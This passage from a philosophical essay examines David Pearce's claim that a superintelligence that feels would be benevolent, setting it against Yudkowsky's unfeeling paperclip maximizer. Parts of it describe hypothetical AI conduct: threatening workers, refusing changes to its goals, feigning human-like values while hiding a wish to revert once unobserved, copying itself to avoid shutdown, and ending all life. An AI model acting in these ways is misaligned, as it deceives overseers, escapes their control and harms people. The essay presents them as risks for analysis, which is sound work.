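However, an egoist can act only to prevent his own agony without believing that he is the centre of the universe. He can agree that every agony is equally bad for whoever feels it. His selfishness may be as arbitrary as the indifference of Parfit's man to future Tuesdays, but Bostrom argued that such a man could be irrational in this way and still plan superbly. To refute the general orthogonality thesis, Pearce has to show that a selfish superintelligence is impossible, and the pension argument shows at most that it would be unreasonable.

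Pearce has given two accounts of why it would be unreasonable. In 2013, he set aside moral realism (the belief in objective moral facts) and argued that it is irrational to arbitrarily favour a weak preference over a strong one. Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer isn't trying to satisfy preferences in general, so it makes no mistake by its own standards when it ignores them. But in his 2013 message Pearce also described the pleasure-pain axis as revealing the world's "inbuilt metric" of value, which is close to the objective value he asserted to Joy in 2025. The later account suits his argument better, because we might expect a superintelligence to discover an objective fact. However, it also requires him to explain how feeling pleasure and pain reveals objective value.

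Carlsmith argues that knowing how pleasure feels doesn't settle whether anyone ought to promote it. He is discussing a view he calls "meta-ethical hedonism", which he associates with Pearce among others. On this view, people know that pleasure is good and pain is bad as directly as they know what red looks like to them, and they know nothing else about value so securely. Carlsmith is willing to grant that people have this direct knowledge, but he thinks it reveals only that pleasure *feels* good, which even someone who believes in no values at all can accept.

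If goodness is something over and above the natural world, being aware of pleasure doesn't give anyone access to it, because pleasure is part of the natural world. If goodness is a natural property, such as pleasantness, someone still has to argue that the two are identical, since feeling pleasure doesn't show that they are. Carlsmith classes Pearce's published view as one that identifies goodness with a natural property.

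Carlsmith illustrates the problem with Phoebe, a physicist who loves her work and family and has formally refused to enter an "experience machine", which would give her a more pleasant but unreal life. Allan, an altruist, drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Many people feel strongly that Allan has wronged her. A hedonist can dispute that feeling, but Carlsmith thinks direct knowledge of pleasure gives the hedonist no advantage in doing so. He accepts that there may be some connection between consciousness and value that nobody yet understands, but he doubts that it would favour pleasure over everything else.

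Pearce could fall back on the weaker claim that suffering matters, whatever else does. That is easier to believe, but it wouldn't determine a superintelligence's goals, because it leaves open how much suffering matters compared with Phoebe's freedom or anything else.

### Minds without pleasure or pain

Pearce's argument applies only to minds that feel pleasure and pain, and a mind might be conscious without feeling either. He thinks this could be true of inorganic quantum computers, if they turn out to have unified experience. He told Vinding that he saw no more reason to expect them to feel pleasure and pain than to experience the taste of garlic, and guessed that they would have experiences that people have no name for. He called this "an intuition, not a rigorous argument". His reason, he told Joy, is that he thinks pleasure and pain depend on special properties of carbon and liquid water.

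Chalmers describes similar minds, which he calls Vulcans after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans perceive, think and act consciously but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He thinks they could still have goals, such as advancing science, because they could judge those goals important and be motivated by that judgement. He also thinks conscious AI systems without such feelings may well arrive before ones that have them, because engineers know much more about building perception and reasoning than emotion.

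Pearce has asked how anything could matter without hedonic tone. Declan Smithies gives him some support in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, using Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear anything, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on or from the thought of it. Smithies argues that this man has no reason to turn them on, and that Vulcans likewise have no reason to pursue their science.

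But Smithies agrees that Vulcans could be motivated, so lacking a good reason to pursue paperclips would not stop a Vulcan from pursuing them. His theory is awkward for Pearce in another way. He holds that desiring something for its own sake involves a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of it, and that this pleasure provides a reason to pursue it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. Parents who take pleasure in the thought of their children's welfare have a reason to promote it. By the same logic, a superintelligence that took pleasure in the thought of paperclips would have some reason to make them.

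A simple division between zombies and sentient minds therefore leaves out a class that matters.

| Kind of superintelligence | Unified experience? | Pleasure and pain? | Goals, on Pearce's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital zombie | No | No | More or less any |
| Vulcan or inorganic quantum mind | Yes | Probably not | More or less any |
| Full-spectrum mind with hedonic tone | Yes | Yes | The end of suffering |

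Pearce should accept the orthogonality thesis for conscious minds that feel no pleasure or pain, as well as for machines without consciousness. He holds that only pleasure and pain reveal what is good and bad, so a conscious mind that felt neither would be as ignorant of value as a machine without consciousness. If he is wrong about binding and engineers build a conscious digital computer, consciousness alone would not make its goals better.

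### What feeling minds would converge on

Pearce doesn't expect the minds in the last row to favour human beings when they abolish suffering. He writes that a full-spectrum superintelligence would no more be specially friendly to humans than a godlike one would be to "Aryans", and he doubts that a benevolent one would want people, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to survive in their present form. He thinks it might turn a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel" but could not wantonly hurt anyone. He told Joy more bluntly that archaic humans, along with all other animals, should be "reprogrammed or retired".

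Many people, like Phoebe, would see this as something done to them against their will. Pearce tells more conservative audiences that raising people's baseline of happiness would leave their values and relationships intact. Yudkowsky grew up thinking he had a duty to become as happy as possible, but after giving up Pearce's view he decided he didn't want to be extremely happy all the time.

Minds that felt everything might not even agree with each other. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who holds that only preventing suffering ultimately matters. Classical utilitarians also count pleasure, and he thinks their view would oblige a superintelligence to destroy even a blissful civilisation if it could rearrange the matter to hold more pleasure. Both sides can appeal to how experiences feel. Pearce isn't certain that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure, and mentions starving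 rats that won't cross an electrified grid for food but will cross it to stimulate their own reward circuits.

Pearce wants future beings to live entirely between pleasure and "superpleasure", with suffering first impossible and eventually inconceivable. But he thinks nobody can know how bad agony is without feeling it. These beings would therefore lack the knowledge that was supposed to guide them, and would have to rely on records and genetic safeguards to keep suffering from coming back.

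A superintelligence that cared only about preventing suffering might consider ending all life painlessly. Pearce knows this objection and says he does not advocate such a plan. He argues that a negative utilitarian should want a magnificent future, because even disappointment at a lesser one would be a kind of suffering. But he also told Joy that it would have been better if life had never existed. He works to improve life partly because the world has no "OFF switch", which a superintelligence might be able to build.

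## What a machine without feelings could understand and do

If Pearce is right about binding, the most capable systems engineers build in the coming years will feel nothing. He thinks this will prevent them from becoming superintelligent. Yudkowsky thinks a machine without any feelings could still outwit everyone.

### What Pearce thinks a zombie would miss

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce compares an unfeeling "superintelligence" to a supposedly intelligent person who could never grasp basic arithmetic or the second law of thermodynamics. Pain is part of the natural world, but a zombie doesn't know what pain feels like. Pearce sees no algorithm by which it could work this out from what it does know, and he thinks it couldn't even find out that it was a zombie.

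Pearce thinks a zombie would also fail to understand why anything matters. For the sake of argument, he imagines a world physically identical to this one in which nobody feels anything. Surgeons there would still give patients anaesthetics, but the drugs would be a waste of taxpayers' money. Falling into boiling oil would only be an outcome that an information processor ranks low among its preferences. He concludes that a machine without feelings can be a savant or a tool, but it can't be superintelligent if it can't tell what is important.

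Pearce rejects the objection that feeling matters morally but makes no difference to what a machine can do. He argues that people's experiences cause them to talk and write about those experiences, so consciousness must have effects. He therefore calls epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, "a philosophy of mind whose truth would forbid its own articulation". He told Joy that consciousness can't be like the texture of chess pieces, which makes no difference to the play.

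This is a good argument against epiphenomenalism. Functionalists can accept it, because they think experience is part of the mechanism that produces the talk. But it shows only that experience has effects in people, and something else might have the same effects in a machine. Pearce himself gives an example in the postings collected by HedWeb (2026). Binding helps most people play better chess than someone with simultanagnosia, who sees one object at a time, yet the chess program Stockfish, which Pearce considers a zombie, beats everybody.

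Language models are an awkward case for Pearce because they talk about consciousness too. He attributes this to their training on texts by people, some of whom discuss consciousness in depth. That is plausible, and it saves his argument, since human experience is still among the causes of what the models write. It also means that a system can talk about consciousness without being conscious.

### Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer

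Pearce's paperclip fetishist makes paperclips because they feel wonderful to him. When Pearce described him in 2013, Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't the idea at all. The machine he had in mind works in three steps:

1. It builds a model of which actions lead to which states of the world. It starts out favouring simple hypotheses and adjusts their probabilities as data come in from its sensors.
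2. It searches for the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips.
3. It carries out that action.

In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximizes Σ P(*s* | *a*) × N(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*. Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to *s*, and N(*s*) is the number of paperclips in *s*.

Suppose the machine can either threaten a factory's workers or pay them. Threats have a 60% chance of producing 10 million paperclips and otherwise produce none, while payment is certain to produce 5 million. The expected output is 6 million with threats and 5 million with payment, so the machine threatens the workers. Their terror affects this choice only if it changes one of these numbers, for example because terrified workers are more likely to run away.

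The calculation doesn't require pleasure or pain. Yudkowsky contrasted this machine, which only predicts how many paperclips each action will produce, with agents that learn by reinforcement and repeat whatever has been rewarding. He concluded that anyone who rules out such a machine must also rule out superintelligences that can accurately make these predictions. Once a machine can do that calculation, an engineer can connect the result to its motors.

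This design is idealised, because no real machine could consider every possible outcome. Engineers make today's AI systems by training neural networks, which may not have a goal this clearly defined. But the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so a close approximation would be enough, and it is hard to see why the machine Yudkowsky describes would need feelings.

### Two meanings of "understand"

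Yudkowsky claimed that a machine without feelings could fully understand happiness. It could know exactly how much Pearce wanted to be happy and why he wrote papers about it, and never be surprised by anything he did, while having no happiness of its own and no sympathy for him. Yudkowsky held that knowing something means narrowing down the states the universe could be in, so a machine that had done this would have nothing left to learn.

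By "understanding", Pearce meant more than the ability to predict behavior. He said that someone who has never sensed the world by echolocation doesn't fully understand bats, however well they predict what bats do. One of his defenders asked how a machine that had learned which stimulus produces which response could tell that pain *hurts*. Yudkowsky replied that if knowing a feeling means having it, then Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximizer, because otherwise he would be making paperclips.

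Another participant said that the two sides disagreed only about a word, which is largely right as far as power over the world is concerned. One critic imagined a paperclip enthusiast that is useless with machinery and works as a village's therapist and life coach. It solves the villagers' personal problems, and in return they bend wire into paperclips. It may have no idea how those problems feel, but it understands them well enough to get its paperclips made.

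The disagreement would be about more than the meaning of a word if some task required a machine to have feelings. Pearce's best candidate is the study of consciousness. In 2026 he asked several chatbots whether an unfeeling AI could discover the complete physical theory of consciousness if it had unlimited computing power, robotic laboratories, access to people's testimony and the ability to build nervous systems. He distinguished between knowing facts about experiences, identifying their physical basis and knowing what they are like.

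A machine without feelings should be able to learn a lot about feelings and their physical basis, since human scientists also rely on other people's reports. It would not know what an experience is like. That would be a real gap in its knowledge, but it's hard to think of a plan for making paperclips that would fail because of it. If the machine needed someone to explore a strange state of mind, it could hire a person.

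Pearce has suggested that felt understanding can hinder the study of suffering. In another posting on HedWeb, he writes that people can study suffering extensively only if they don't deeply understand it, because anyone who really understood suicidal despair would go insane. He adds that he doesn't really understand what he is writing about. If both claims are true, his own work depends on detached knowledge.

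Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, uses "intelligence" to mean prediction and planning. So the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivated everyone who understood them, because an excellent planner might be unable to understand them, as Pearce thinks machines without consciousness are.

But this defence doesn't cover a superintelligence that has the missing faculty. If understanding moral facts compels action, that superintelligence could not have just any goal. Bostrom could then defend only the weaker claim that, for more or less any goal, *some* highly intelligent agent could have it.

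### A simulation that feels

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer predicts people by modelling them, and a commenter called Kawoomba pointed out that the models might feel something. If the machine can predict a person almost perfectly, it may contain a program that works just as the person does. Anyone who thinks that feeling depends on how a system works should then accept that the program feels what the person feels. If the person is in pain, part of the machine would be too, and people say that someone is in pain even when only part of the brain produces the pain.

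Yudkowsky answered that a good prediction doesn't always require a full copy. He gave the example of Goodstein sequences, which are sequences of whole numbers that can grow enormously but always eventually reach zero. One program could work through a whole sequence and another could just print zero, and they would give the same answer. Still, he thought it quite likely that some of the machine's models would have feelings. A designer who cared about people would want the machine to avoid creating such models, but a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid it.

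The machine might therefore cause a great deal of suffering just by thinking about people. Another commenter said this suffering would not change its plans unless the simulated people had some influence over its planning or its motors. The machine might even work out that causing suffering is wrong, but this would no more change what it does than painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock would make the rock swerve to avoid someone's head.

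Pearce can reply that a program on a classical computer never feels anything, but he has described a similar arrangement himself. After reading about a dish of human brain cells that could play the video game *Doom*, he suggested that engineers might add a "sentient module" to a zombie AI. The module could explore experience as well as any mind could, but he thinks the AI would have no access to what the module felt.

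Pearce would count the module as a mind but not the rest of the system, so this case doesn't contradict his claim about superintelligences that feel. But it makes that claim less reassuring, because a system could contain feeling, and even depend on it for some of its work, while an unfeeling part made all the decisions. We would need to know how the parts were connected to tell whether feeling would affect the system's goals.

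### A machine that becomes conscious

Pearce then considered an unfeeling maximizer that somehow "stumbled upon" consciousness, which he thought would be a momentous discovery about the natural world. He doubted that the machine could learn what agony is and leave its goals unchanged, because superior intelligence includes a readiness to question one's basic assumptions. If it discovered bliss instead, he thought it might trade all the paperclips in the world for more.

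Yudkowsky's machine evaluates changes to itself as it evaluates everything else, by predicting how many paperclips will result. Caring about pain would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would reject that change. The discovery would give it a new belief, which it would use, like its other beliefs, to make more paperclips.

One commenter described when the machine might accept. If people could destroy any machine that didn't share their concerns, becoming more like them might be the best way to keep making paperclips. The machine could then give itself joy and pain, and tie both firmly to paperclips. It could also hide a wish to change back once people stopped watching.

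This is convincing for changes the machine can consider beforehand, but Pearce's word "stumbled" suggests an accident, which could bypass the calculation. If a fault connected a new capacity for pain to the part that chooses actions, the machine might well start avoiding pain. But the fault would have changed its goals, and a different fault could have given it the goal of making staples. Pearce needs the machine to change because it has *understood* something, and he doesn't explain how understanding would alter a procedure that only counts paperclips.

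Pearce's theory of binding implies that digital computers can't stumble on consciousness, so the question would matter only for machines built on other hardware.

### Whether zombies are dangerous

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce sees "at least a notional risk" that an unfeeling machine will unknowingly fill the world with bliss or misery. Such a machine would first have to get control of the world's matter, and he doubts that any will.

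In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce argues that a simple-minded human could switch a computer off at the mains. To prevent this, the computer would need surveillance and control everywhere, and would have to persuade people in real time to protect its power supply. He thinks predicting everyone's actions by calculation alone is intractable. That is probably true if the predictions have to be perfect, but a machine with the goal of staying on could rely on predictions that are right most of the time, or copy itself to other computers.

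Pearce's point about surveillance is also less convincing now. In the abstract of a 2025 talk on HedWeb, he looks forward to AI that can monitor and manage "every cubic metre of the planet" for the good of wild animals. He once thought a dangerous machine would have trouble getting this sort of access, but he now hopes people will provide it.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people would, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Pearce commented before he had read the book, and said it might change his mind. He doubted that "ignoramus AI" threatened life, given that it knows nothing of experience. He wrote that those who predict doom must make a convincing case for epiphenomenalism, which he described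 as the view that conscious minds are irrelevant or redundant to general intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares need to show only that consciousness is redundant in a machine, not that it is irrelevant. Consciousness may do a great deal in human beings and still be redundant in a machine that gets the same results another way, as it is in Stockfish, so a person can accept this without being an epiphenomenalist.

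Pearce hasn't become more worried since. "Don't be afraid of zombies," he wrote in 2026, adding that the only intelligent systems that scare him are male humans. He thinks most risks from AI are "moonshine", but a few are too nasty to put in print.

Pearce's friend Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute took a different view in his reply to Gordon Worley's objection to Pearce's essay. He distinguished causal power from full-spectrum intelligence. A zombie AI could "take over the world", he wrote, in the sense of deciding what the future looks like, but it would be limited because it couldn't investigate unfamiliar kinds of experience. He added that none of this was a reason not to worry about unfeeling AI. His view fits Pearce's premises better than Pearce's own reassurance does, because those premises concern what a zombie can know about experience and leave open how much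 it can do.

Pearce also thinks that, given a sound theory of consciousness and binding, engineers could build unfeeling AIs, or zombies, that reliably detect sentient beings and treat them well. He doubts that biological humans could ever reach suffering animals on other planets, if any exist, so he thinks only digital AI could rescue them.

These machines would have to act kindly without understanding why kindness matters. This is possible if the orthogonality thesis is true of them, since their builders could in principle give them good goals as easily as bad ones. The builders would still have to choose the right goal. Pearce likes the Buddha's wish that all living things should be delivered from suffering, but he notes that a superintelligence told simply to end suffering "might opt for the most elegant solution", which would be to end life. Worrying about this outcome means accepting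 that a machine without feelings could be dangerous.

The machines would also need a correct theory of which things can feel. Pearce thinks he may know the physical signature of sentience, but nobody has tested his idea. If he were wrong that digital minds can't feel, machines built on his theory would ignore their feelings. In May 2026, he told an audience at Berkeley to beware of what his slides call "moral catastrophes born of bad philosophising".

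### What machines could do by 2026

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2012, since updated), Pearce grants that computers can model the weather or a nuclear reaction with superhuman speed and accuracy, but says that in other respects they "are just tools and toys". He writes that a bumblebee can comprehensively outclass Alpha Dog, a four-legged robot, out in the open. He is describing Moravec's paradox, the observation that logic and mathematics are easier to program than the physical skills that come naturally to animals. He argues that engineers would have to solve the binding problem to resolve the paradox.

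Machines have since done much more than model the weather. By September 2025, according to AI Frontiers, AI systems were drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematical problems and diagnosing medical conditions at expert level. Carmakers have also begun testing humanoid robots in their factories.

A factory is much more orderly than a meadow, so the bumblebee may still outperform robots in a meadow. But engineers have built robots that can work in a factory without first solving the binding problem. Pearce expected computers to be good at formal reasoning, so the mathematics is less of a surprise for him, but a system that can also draft a legal brief is hard to dismiss as a toy.

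In recent posts on HedWeb, Pearce concedes more to machines than he does in the essay. He writes that zombie AI now outperforms humans in most cognitive domains, and that he is "very cautious" about how intelligent zombies might become. He is confident only that they will never be minds. He also thinks that *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, has a mind. If he is right about both, the worm has binding and machines that outperform people at most mental tasks lack it, so binding is a poor guide to general ability.

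Pearce still calls binding a "computational superpower". When Elon Musk predicted that AI would soon beat people in every field, Pearce replied that only biological minds can explore the billions of kinds of experience that nobody has yet had. He may be right, but that is one field, and an AI could do very well in the others without binding.

Pearce accepts that today's AI systems feel nothing. If they did feel anything, his binding argument would be wrong, because they run on classical computers. If he is right, machines without feelings can already solve advanced mathematical problems and diagnose illnesses, so a machine can be very capable without feeling. This is consistent with his view of orthogonality, since he already thinks an unfeeling machine could have more or less any goal, but it removes most of his reason for thinking that such a machine would be too ignorant to be dangerous.
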